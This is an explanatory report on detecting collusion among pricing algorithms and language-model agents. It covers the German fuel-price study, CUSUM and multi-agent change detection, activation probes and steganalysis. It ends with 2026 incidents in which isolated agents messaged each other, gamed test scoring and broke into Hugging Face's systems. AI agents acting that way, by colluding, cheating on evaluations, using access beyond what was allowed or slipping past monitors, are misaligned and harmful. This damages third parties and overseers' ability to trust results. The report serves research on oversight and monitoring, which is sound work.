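A simple comparison of adopters with other stations showed almost no effect on margins (the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price). But stations may have adopted the software because their local market was changing, which would distort the comparison. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted as an instrument, something that affects adoption but should not affect margins in any other way. This share affects adoption because headquarters often helps with the cost of new technology. With this correction, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or 9%. Clark and Ershov put the increase at about 15% in the final version.

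An algorithm may raise margins by predicting demand better, without weakening competition. If so, stations with no local rival should gain too. Stations alone in their postcode gained 0.3 cents, and stations with rivals gained 0.9. But the 95% confidence interval for the lone stations runs from about −0.7 to 1.3 cents. It includes both zero and 0.9, so lone stations may have gained either nothing or as much as stations with rivals.

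The results for postcodes with exactly two stations are more persuasive. Margins did not rise when only one station adopted the software, but they rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, when both did. If better demand forecasts explained the rise, a station should have gained whatever software its rival used. In the final version, which also includes markets with three stations, Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40%. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company named in the study.

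### What changed before margins did

Assad and colleagues split the time after both stations had adopted into three periods. The table compares each period with markets where neither station had adopted.

| Months since both stations adopted | Margin, cents per litre | Chance of following a rival's price cut within five minutes | Share of days on which the usually dearer station is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
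| 0–6 | +0.6 (not significant) | +6 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| 7–12 | +1.2 (significant only at the 10% level) | +8 points | −6 points |
| More than 12 | +3.9 | +23 points | −21 points |

Within six months, stations were following each other's price cuts more often, but margins were clearly higher only after a year. Stations did not follow price rises more often, so faster software alone does not explain the change. A station that expects its rival to match every cut within minutes has little to gain from cutting. Tracking these responses might therefore have given a warning several months before most of the harm.

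The exact timing is uncertain. Only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters, and few of those had a long record after adoption. The margin estimate for the last period has a confidence interval from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents, which overlaps with the intervals for the earlier periods. The figure of −21 points cannot be literally right, since the usually more expensive station was the cheaper one on only about 10% of days to begin with. The researchers also used response time as one of the markers to identify adopters, so this selection could account for some of the increase in quick responses, though it would not explain why only responses to price cuts increased.

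Assad and colleagues see the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. If the algorithms had merely failed to learn to compete, as in the "spurious" collusion described earlier, margins should have risen at once and perhaps fallen later. Assad and colleagues add that margins in Calvano and colleagues' simulations barely rose for about 500,000 rounds, which they equate to at least a year. But the German stations changed prices nine times a day, and at that rate 500,000 rounds would take about 150 years, so the similar delay is weak evidence unless the software did most of its learning offline.

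### Objections to inferred adoption

Nobody has confirmed that the stations labelled as adopters used pricing algorithms. Harrington (2024) writes that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, was widely adopted in Germany, and a trade magazine advertised it there in 2017. But the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. Other suppliers had German customers, but their market shares are unknown.

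The break test is also very easy to trigger. Of 13,022 stations, 12,919 had a significant break in the number of price changes, so a break in that marker alone is almost no evidence of adoption. The classification depends on two breaks coinciding, which can happen by chance. If break dates were unrelated and spread evenly over the roughly 110 weeks that the test allows, two markers would break within four weeks of each other at about 8% of stations. With three markers, at least one pair would coincide at about 22% of stations. Many stations had no rival close enough for response times to be measured, but chance alone could still lead to about 1,800 stations being classified as adopters, more than half the number found.

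Assad and colleagues tried stricter definitions of adoption, such as breaks within two weeks of each other or breaks in both petrol and diesel prices, and still found higher margins. It seems uncommon for a station to look like an adopter only because it was responding to one, since in 390 of the two-station markets only one station ever received the label. The results also held without the markets that had Shell stations, where Shell's promise to match nearby prices for loyalty-card holders could have made stations look like adopters.

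Assad and colleagues argue that labelling errors make their estimates too low, because some real adopters count as non-adopters. This is true of a simple comparison between the two groups, but using an instrument can reverse the bias. The method in effect divides the rise in margins linked to a brand's support for the software by the rise in labelled adoption. If that support leads ten more stations in a hundred to adopt but only seven of them are labelled as adopters, the estimated effect per station is too large by a factor of 10/7. A brand may also introduce the software together with a new pricing policy, which could raise margins by itself. As a check, they used the quality of local broadband as an alternative instrument for the effect on individual stations and got similar results. They could not do this for the two-station markets, because their broadband data did not distinguish between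 stations in the same postcode.

### A test that runs as the data arrive

The Quandt test needs data from both sides of a break. Assad and colleagues left out the first and last 15% of weeks, so they could not date a break in about the last five months of a three-year record. Repeating the test every week with new data would also produce more and more false alarms. Raising an alarm quickly requires a method designed for continuous use.

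The standard one is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) for factory production. The monitor specifies how likely each observation x is under normal behaviour, f₀(x), and under the behaviour it is looking for, f₁(x). It then updates a score after each round:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0.$$

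The score rises when an observation fits the suspicious behaviour better than normal behaviour, and falls when it fits normal behaviour better. The score never drops below zero, so a long period of honest behaviour cannot push it far down and delay a later alarm. The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a petrol station normally follows 20% of its rival's price cuts within five minutes, and the monitor wants to detect a rise to 40%. Each cut the station follows within five minutes adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 to the score, and each cut it doesn't follow in that time subtracts 0.29.

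| Rival's price cut | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed? | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Score | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 2.48 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm would come at the tenth cut. The change probably began just after the score was last at zero, which in this run was after the fifth cut. A threshold this low would cause frequent false alarms, so a real monitor would set it much higher.

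### How long the alarm takes

When nothing has changed, the chance that a score starting from zero reaches h before it returns to zero is at most e⁻ʰ. The average time between false alarms is therefore at least eʰ rounds, and a monitor that accepts one false alarm in γ rounds can set h = ln γ. After a change, the score rises on average by the information per round, I, which is the average of ln(f₁/f₀) under the new behaviour. Dividing the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb gives

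$$\text{detection delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}.$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit of information is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. A signal of 0.02 nats per round is weak. An agent's average price rising by a fifth of its usual standard deviation would produce such a signal, as would a correlation of 0.2 between the actions of two previously independent agents.

| What the monitor watches, at 0.02 nats per round | Approximate delay |
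|---|---|
| One agent, one false alarm in 10,000 rounds | 460 rounds |
| 1,000 agents, one false alarm in 10,000 rounds among all of them | 810 rounds |
| One agent, seen in only one round in ten | 4,600 rounds |
| 1,000 agents, each seen in one round in ten | 8,100 rounds |

If the monitor used the single-agent threshold for all 1,000 agents, it would raise a false alarm about every ten rounds on average. To keep the total at one in 10,000 rounds, each agent's test may give only one in ten million. This raises the threshold from ln 10,000 = 9.2 to ln 10,000,000 = 16.1 and makes the delay 75% longer. Missing rounds lengthen the delay far more because they reduce the information the test receives. Fewer observations also mean fewer chances for a false alarm, so the monitor could lower its threshold a little, but an alarm for one agent seen in a tenth of rounds would still take about 3,500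 rounds. If a test compares two agents, each seen in a tenth of rounds with independent gaps, the delay grows a hundredfold.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can do much better than this rule when false alarms have to be very rare. When more false alarms are allowed, the rule overestimates the delay for weak signals. For a normally distributed price that shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation, a closer approximation by David Siegmund gives delays of about 220 rounds for one agent and 560 for 1,000.

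The rule suggests that an early warning was possible for the petrol stations, but not easy. If a station followed 20% of its rival's cuts before adoption, the six-point increase in the first six months would raise this to 26%, and each cut would provide about 0.0105 nats of evidence. If one false alarm is allowed per 10,000 cuts, the delay is about 875 cuts, or about six months if the rival cuts its price five times a day. If the same number of false alarms is spread over 1,300 two-station markets, the delay rises to about ten months, still just before margins had clearly risen. The starting rate of 20% and the five cuts a day are assumptions, and responses in an individual market may vary more than this calculation allows.

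The monitor would also have to look for the right size of change. A test designed for a rise to 40% would lose 0.03 points per cut on average if the true rate were 26%, so it would raise an alarm only by chance. The monitor can avoid this by running several tests, each designed for a different size of change, or by estimating the size from the data as they arrive. Both remedies require a somewhat higher threshold.

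### When any few of many agents may change

A monitor of a large population doesn't know which agents will start to collude. It can run a CUSUM for each agent and raise an alarm when any score passes the threshold, as in the calculation for 1,000 agents above. This works well for a small group, but it makes little use of the fact that several agents change at the same time.

In *Efficient Scalable Schemes for Monitoring a Large Number of Data Streams* (2010), Yajun Mei adds up the individual scores instead. Each agent's scores can stay on a local computer that sends the monitor only one number per round. For the price shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, an honest agent's score averages a little under 1, so the total for 1,000 honest agents is around 900 and typically fluctuates by about 30. Once ten agents have changed, their scores together add about 0.2 per round, so they take roughly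 150 rounds to raise the total by 30. A hundred agents take about 15 rounds or less, but two take about 750. Adding up the scores works much better for large groups than for pairs, because fluctuations in the honest agents' scores hide a small change.

In *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection* (2013), Yao Xie and David Siegmund reduce this problem by giving very little weight to agents that have barely changed. For each possible starting round s, they calculate how far agent i's average has risen since then, in units of its standard error. If Uᵢ is this figure, with falls counted as zero, and p₀ is a guess at the share of agents that have changed, the monitor's score is

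$$\max_{s<t}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1-p_0+p_0\,e^{U_i^2/2}\right).$$

With p₀ = 0.01, an agent with U = 1 adds only 0.006 to the score, while one with U = 4 adds 3.4. Several clear changes in the same period therefore raise the score much more than many small fluctuations do. The method estimates the size of each agent's change, so the monitor needn't specify it in advance. If p₀ is far from the true share, detection takes longer.

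Both methods assume the agents' records are independent of one another before the change. As described here, they also look for changes in each agent's own behaviour, so they would miss colluders that become correlated without changing their average prices. To detect those, the monitor could run a CUSUM on every pair of agents. For 1,000 agents at 0.02 nats per round, this raises the delay from 810 rounds to about 1,100, but the extra computing is a bigger burden.

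### Honest agents change too

A CUSUM detects a departure from normal behaviour, whatever its cause. An honest learning agent that discovers a better price can produce the same 0.02 nats per round as a colluder, and would set off the alarm just as quickly.

Normal behaviour also changes over the years. German petrol prices changed about 18 times a day by early 2024, up from four or five times a decade earlier, according to cartel office figures reported by the news site PYMNTS. A test that treated the old figure as normal would by now have raised an alarm for almost every station.

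A change in the law can also cause a sudden break. Since 1 April 2026, German stations have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that the rule raised petrol margins by 5–6 cents a litre and reduced the number of daily price cycles from eight to one. This increase is larger than the one Assad and colleagues found where both stations had adopted pricing software, and it occurred without any change of software. A monitor that compared stations only with their own past would have flagged stations across much of the country in the same week.

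Comparing agents with one another helps rule out changes that affect all of them. The petrol study removed nationwide changes by comparing stations in the same month, and used lone stations as a check because they can learn but have no local rival to collude with. A monitor of other learning agents could run copies of them in a simulation where the rivals' actions are fixed. If the copies change in the same way as the originals, ordinary learning is the more likely explanation. But comparisons between agents, like subtracting each round's average, work poorly if nearly all agents collude.

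Resetting the baseline for normal behaviour every few months also reduces false alarms, but it can hide slow collusion. In the two-station markets, margins took more than a year to rise by about 4 cents. If the increase had been steady, a monitor that reset its baseline every three months would have measured a change of less than 1 cent each time.

A CUSUM is also slower to detect a change because learning agents tend to repeat their last price. If the correlation from one round to the next is 0.9, each round provides only a nineteenth as much information about a lasting change in the average price, so the delay grows from 460 rounds to about 8,700. A monitor that ignored the correlation and kept its old threshold would raise far more false alarms than planned.

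### Warning signs before a shift

An even earlier alarm might come from changes in how prices fluctuate. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and co-authors describe how lakes, climates and financial markets may recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Suppose the distance x of a price from its usual level follows

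$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\text{noise}.$$

The closer φ is to 1, the longer a disturbance lasts. The correlation between one round and the next is φ, and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold, even though the disturbances are no bigger. A monitor could therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation before the average price moves.

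There appear to be no published tests of whether these signs precede collusion among learning agents. The signs may be unreliable because agents usually experiment less as they learn, which reduces the variance of their prices and makes each price more like the last, whether they are heading for competition or collusion. A shift to collusion also doesn't have to pass through a tipping point of this kind. An agent that picks the price with the highest estimated value can jump to another price when that price's estimate becomes the highest, without any slowing beforehand.

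Even where the signs exist, they take time to measure. Detecting a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.6 with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate takes about 860 rounds before the change and another 860 after it. A CUSUM can detect many direct changes in price sooner than that. A fair test would compare simulated markets that end in collusion with similar ones that end in competition, and check whether the signs differ before prices do.

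There is more evidence that a tendency to follow price cuts is an early sign of collusion, but it comes mainly from the German study, and the pattern may not hold for other agents. In Lee's markets of language-model sellers, responses to undercutting became rarer as prices settled, so a monitor that relied on an increase in these responses would have missed the collusion.

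## Groups of language-model agents: what messages and internal activations add

A company that runs its own language-model agents can have more evidence than a regulator watching petrol prices. It may be able to read the agents' messages and the reasoning they write before they act. It may also have white-box access, which lets it inspect their activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). These records help only if they contain information that the actions do not. The experiments so far are small, and the main ones involve eight agents or fewer.

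### Measuring the cost to a team

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to measure how much collusion harms a team that is supposed to share a goal. It has three tasks. In the first, each agent picks one software ticket or none, and the team scores more if the tickets suit the agents' skills and no two agents pick the same one. In the second, agents schedule patients for hospital departments while a provisioner agent distributes supplies. In the third, agents agree on meeting times.

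A known formula turns the agents' choices into a team score, so the researchers can calculate the best possible result and what each agent would have earned by choosing differently. If F is the team's score, x the actual choices, x* the best ones, and rᵢ the part of the score credited to agent i, then

$$\Delta=F(x^{*})-F(x),\qquad \delta_i=\max_{x_i'}\,r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x).$$

Δ is the team's overall regret. δᵢ is agent i's own regret, with the other agents' choices x₋ᵢ held fixed. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the colluders' average regret.

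Suppose A, B and C would earn the following points on four tickets, and a second agent on the same ticket earns nothing.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The best division gives ticket 2 to A, ticket 3 to B and ticket 1 to C, for 22 points. But A and B privately agree to take tickets 1 and 2, and tell C that ticket 3 is already taken. C takes ticket 4 and the team scores 17 points, so the overall regret is 5. Given what the others did, neither A nor B could have earned more, while C could have earned 3 more with ticket 3. The coalition advantage is therefore 3.

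Each measure can miss collusion that the other detects. If C had noticed that ticket 3 was free, it would have had no regret, because A already held ticket 1. The coalition advantage would then be zero even though A and B had each gained a point at C's expense, and only the overall regret of 2 would indicate a problem. In the hospital task, the reverse happened when the provisioner belonged to a coalition instructed to benefit itself quietly. Overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams, but the coalition usually had an advantage.

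Honest agents also make mistakes, so a monitor has to compare regret with that of similar teams that do not collude. Computing the coalition advantage also requires knowing who the colluders are. Nakamura and colleagues choose the colluders, but an outside monitor would have to search for them.

### When messages and actions disagree

Nakamura and colleagues compared actions with messages by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. They ran 19 language models on the same ten task instances with and without the channel. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. In a further condition, the pair had both the channel and instructions to maximise its own joint reward.

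| | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instructions | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence of hidden collusion, in which agents favour each other without saying so, because about half the models would show a higher advantage by chance. The average advantage rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel had no reliable effect on actions. It did reliably raise the average rating of messages, by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

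Even the higher ratings may not indicate collusion. On one of the rating scales, a 2 stands for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one sample message from the private channel, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good teammate would. The judge is also imprecise. Its ranking of 36 transcripts correlated at 0.67 with the consensus of three people on whether collusion had occurred, but only at about 0.4 on attempts to influence or deceive other agents.

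A larger test of GPT-4.1-mini, over 50 task instances, found that the private channel affected actions, raising the coalition advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues had picked this model because its advantage was high in the first test, so they treat the result as exploratory. If the effect is real, a monitor would need about 74 pairs of runs, one with the channel and one without, to detect it with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate.

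Agents may also plan to collude and then fail, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In a team of six Kimi-K2 agents, the largest group size they state, two agents had instructions to collude. The two gained little even when they chose their tickets first, and they passed over better tickets that were still available. Monitoring only their messages would have raised an alarm about a plan that did almost no harm, but the attempt would have been missed if only their choices were monitored.

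Reading private messages can still reduce harm. In another experiment, a monitor built on GPT-5.4-mini read the private channel and reported any coordination it found to the whole team. Over 40 task instances, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who does which task, so it would also flag harmless planning.

### Written reasoning

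Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a pricing agent's reasoning might show that it is trying to avoid a price war. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well such reasoning matches behaviour. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in two-seller markets, and eight of them also did so in three-seller markets, the largest in the study.

Lee and Park compared reasoning with prices in two ways. For the structural match, they listed the causes and effects that a seller mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting the seller's sales, and checked them against the statistical links in the market's record. For the intent divergence, they classified each round's reasoning and price as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and measured how much the proportions differed between reasoning and prices. The table shows five of the models.

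| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Structural match, two sellers (1 = perfect) | Intent divergence, two sellers (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | −157% | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Of the nine models, GPT-5 described the market's workings most accurately, but it still kept prices above the competitive level. Across all nine, the accuracy of these descriptions did not correlate significantly with profit gain. A monitor therefore cannot tell from the accuracy of a model's reasoning whether its pricing is honest or collusive.

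Lee and Park's experiment does not fully support their conclusion that monitoring written reasoning alone cannot detect collusion, because they measured whether the reasoning was accurate, not whether a reader could identify the colluders from it. They report that cooperative intent was explicit in the Claude models' reasoning and that a regulator could recognise coordination from it. The open-source models used no cooperative language, and most priced below the competitive level. A simple search for such language might therefore have worked fairly well in this experiment, though it would have missed Mistral's small price rise.

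The intent measure is also poorly suited to a stable cartel. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is clearly higher than the rival's last price, so two sellers who both charge the monopoly price in every round would count as neutral. A low divergence could then mean that their reasoning sounded neutral too.

### Scoring each agent's activations

Agents that hide their messages or write misleading reasoning may still process information differently when they collude. Researchers can look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that is usually a weighted sum of a model's activations. They train the probe on agents they know to be colluding or honest. A high score means that an agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data.

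Rose and colleagues developed a framework called HELIOS for combining the scores of several agents, and a benchmark called NARCBench for testing the combinations. The main setting has four agents, two of whom collude. To see how the rules differ, suppose the monitor can convert each agent's score into a likelihood ratio Lᵢ, which is how many times more likely the score is if the agent colludes than if it doesn't. If the scores are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio for a group is the product of its members' ratios. The monitor can then

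- take the largest product over all groups of two or more agents, known as the generalised likelihood ratio, or
- average the products over all such groups, in case several groups fit the scores almost equally well.

Simpler rules were also tested. Peak Suspicion uses only the highest score, while Deception Split uses the gap between the higher and lower scores. Another rule ignores the probe and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

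| Likelihood ratios of the four agents | Highest ratio | Best group's product | Average over the 11 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 0.5, 0.4 | 6 | 30 | 6.8 |
| 12, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |

The first set of scores suggests a pair of colluders, and the second suggests a single odd agent. Peak Suspicion ranks the second set as more suspicious, but both group rules rank the first higher. No rule was best on every task in the experiments.

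The number of groups need not make the calculation slow. With independent scores, the average over all groups of two or more is

$$\frac{\prod_i(1+L_i)-1-\sum_i L_i}{2^n-n-1},$$

which takes only a few operations per agent. The best group is also easy to find, because it contains every agent whose ratio is above 1, or the two highest if fewer than two are. But among 1,000 honest agents, many ratios will exceed 1 by chance, so the product can become enormous without any collusion. A monitor would have to set its threshold on honest groups of the same size.

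HELIOS can also check for collusion after every round. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by each new likelihood ratio. If nobody colludes and the model of honest behaviour is correct, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Raising the alarm at 100 therefore limits the chance of even one false alarm over the whole run, whereas a cumulative-sum test limits how often false alarms occur. If the ratio is 1.5 in every round, the score passes 100 after 12 rounds. To reach 100 in a discussion of only four rounds, the ratio would have to average about 3.2.

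### From instructed to emergent collusion

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios, in which some agents had instructions to steer a decision. They then tested the probes, without further training, on other tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews and a blackjack game in which two players used hidden signals. They report most results as AUROC, the probability that a random collusive episode scores higher than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

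In the blackjack game, the best rule for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts without examples could not separate the two kinds of game. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal hidden communication that a reader would miss, at least when the colluders are told to use it.

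Detection was less reliable when collusion emerged without instructions, in environments other researchers built. In one of these environments, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that relied on the transcript would have missed nearly all of them. The NARCBench probes transferred only partly to these environments. Rose and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on instructed collusion may not fully capture the emergent kind, which a monitor is more likely to face in practice.

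A detector with an AUROC near 1 can still miss many cases of collusion. If the scores of collusive and non-collusive episodes are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of collusive episodes at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83%. Rose and colleagues cite a later study in which colluders knew that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked the agents almost as well, but a fixed threshold could catch far fewer colluders than before.

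### What the probes respond to

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent followed them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests this with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Its committees have three to eight agents, who talk in public for four rounds and then vote for one of two options. From one agent to all but one may collude, and the instructions arrive in the first, second or third round.

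Some agents received the same instructions as the colluders but refused to follow them. The published NARCBench probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents, flagged 88% of colluders but also falsely flagged 85% of refusers.

Training a new probe with refusers as honest examples raised the AUROC to 1.00. But the refusers' prompts included a note that they had declined, which the probe could detect. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' context, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Some of this drop may have occurred because the probe had not been trained on contexts shortened in this way.

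The timing of the test can also inflate results. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but detects nothing before it. A probe tested after the vote may therefore be responding to the outcome of the vote. A fair test scores every attempt to collude before the vote, including those that fail.

Comparisons with monitors that read messages can also mislead, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. Even a perfect monitor of public messages would find nothing in those cases. The study therefore estimates the most that the public record could reveal, which gives the most direct comparison so far of what different monitors can detect.

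| What the monitor uses | Result in the committee task |
|---|---|
| Votes | Nothing before the vote; AUROC 0.990 after it |
| Every agent's public position | 5% of attempts before the vote, at 1% false alarms |
| A probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% of attempts before the vote, at 1% false alarms |
| A live alarm that responds mostly to instructions | 93% of attempts, in the round when the instructions arrive, at 1% false alarms |

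The last result is less useful than it looks, because anyone who can inspect a model's activations can usually also read its instructions, and could find an order to collude there without a probe. A probe adds more when the instructions don't call for collusion and the agent colludes anyway.

To train the probe in the third row, the researchers gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join the collusion. This probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, even without the instructions in the context. In another, preregistered test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights and gave them no instructions to collude. Probes detected these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, even in messages written before any of them argued for the target in public. Activations therefore seem to contain information about an agent's goal or decision,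 although the probes may have partly detected traces of the extra training.

### A monitor outside the models

Ghanem's framework, in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, is for a monitor that has no activations and sees only the outside behaviour of some agents. Its null hypothesis is that their behaviour follows the distribution P₀ expected of honest agents. The alternative is that it follows another distribution, P₁, because some agents are communicating secretly. The monitor doesn't try to decode any messages. It combines five kinds of signal:

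- mutual information between what an agent writes and an outcome that colluders would care about, such as who wins an auction,
- whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than when the monitor shuffles the agents' identities,
- unusual wording compared with a model of normal text for the same situation,
- the timing and frequency of messages and actions, and
- the order and content of the agents' tool calls.

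As in poker, honest behaviour can also produce the first two signals. For example, a supplier with low costs will win more often than one with high costs. The monitor has to learn how strong these links normally are.

The framework sets its alarm threshold by scoring control episodes in which nobody colludes. For a 1% false-positive rate, only 1% of the control scores may lie above the threshold. With 999 control episodes, a new episode raises an alarm if its score ranks among the top ten of the 1,000. A guarantee at 1% requires at least 99 control episodes, and a guarantee at 0.1% requires at least 999. New honest episodes must also resemble the controls. In the committee experiments, the guarantee failed when the researchers merely reworded the prompts.

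Ghanem predicts that if colluders send few enough hidden bits per round, detection from outside will be no better than chance. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows why such a limit is plausible. Let D be the divergence between P₀ and P₁ in each round, in nats. For any test on T independent rounds,

$$\text{power}\ \le\ \text{false-positive rate}+\sqrt{\frac{TD}{2}}.$$

If D is one millionth, a test with a 1% false-positive rate has a power of at most 3.2% after 1,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the bound rises to about 72% and no longer rules out useful detection. The bound therefore depends on both the length of the record and how much the colluders communicate.

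The limit applies to detecting hidden messages, not to detecting tacit collusion, which a forced price cut can still expose.

Ghanem labels the reported results as placeholders, not measurements, so the paper provides no evidence yet on how accurate the five signals are or where the limit lies.

### What each monitor needs

| Study | What the monitor uses | Largest group | What it must have beforehand |
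|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Actions and messages | 6 | The team's scoring formula and, for the coalition advantage, the colluders' identities |
| Lee and Park | Written reasoning and prices | 3 | The reasoning of every seller |
| Rose and colleagues | Activations | 4 in the main setting | Activations from known colluders |
| *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* | Activations | 8 | Activations from known colluders and from agents that refused |
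| *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* | Messages, tool calls and timing of some agents | No measurements | Honest control episodes |

Activations offer a company that controls all the models its best chance of an early warning, as long as the probe responds to more than the agents' instructions. The company would still need to check the agents' actions to see whether an alarm corresponds to any harm. An outside authority has to rely mainly on actions, plus any messages it can obtain.

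Probes, like audits of single sellers, let a monitor catch one colluder in a large population without seeing its partner. As with audits, false alarms accumulate as more agents are tested. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 honest agents at 1%, the rate per agent has to be about one in 100,000. Setting a threshold for that rate from control data alone would take about 100,000 records of honest agents, but the largest benchmark here has fewer than 4,000 episodes in total.

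## OpenAI's agents in 2026: collusion seen from partial records

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 involved far more language-model agents than any of these experiments. In both, agents that OpenAI intended to work alone found a place to exchange messages and used it to cheat on their tasks. This was explicit collusion, and it harmed others. OpenAI could no longer trust its test results, and one group broke into another company's systems. The incidents provide dated evidence of who could have noticed the collusion and when, but no false-positive rate or estimate of statistical power, because nobody was testing for collusion.

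### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a target program and one flaw to use. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, each in its own isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a server meant for downloading software packages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI.

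Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents were looking for another way to get a passing score. Most agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

In principle, this collusion was easy to detect. A monitor of petrol stations has to allow for honest reasons why prices move together, but these agents had no legitimate reason to communicate, so a single message between two of them would have been enough to reveal it. Many agents tried to get past automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by humans.

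The table combines their findings with those in OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date | What was observable | Who noticed | How they read it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | – | Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own |
| Around May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI | OpenAI does not specify | Agents kept using the board |
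| June 27 | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open | A monitoring tool, then OpenAI's responders | Activity from a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The package server failed under the agents' traffic | Monitoring systems, then responders | A break-in at that server | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on July 7 |
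| July 8–10 | Agents set up new message boards and posted over 1,000 messages within hours | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | – | Agents found Hugging Face passwords and shared them |
| July 11–13 | Intruders entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | An attack by an unknown party | Hugging Face locked the intruders out and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer | A possible risk to its own data | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |
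| July 19 | Unusual account activity on the package server | A monitoring tool, then responders | Unexpected behaviour by models, with no known link to Hugging Face | Responders began stopping the runs within six hours |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | The same incident | OpenAI disclosed it the next day |

OpenAI recognised what had happened 69 days after the first note. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face on July 11, two weeks after the June 27 alert and six days after OpenAI began investigating the outage. They obtained it about 60 hours after their first message on the rebuilt server, so even a daily review would have had only two or three chances to stop them.

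The June responders found the message board but let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that a port sweep did not alarm them, since attack-like behaviour is normal in a cybersecurity test. Messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated were much stronger evidence that something was wrong.

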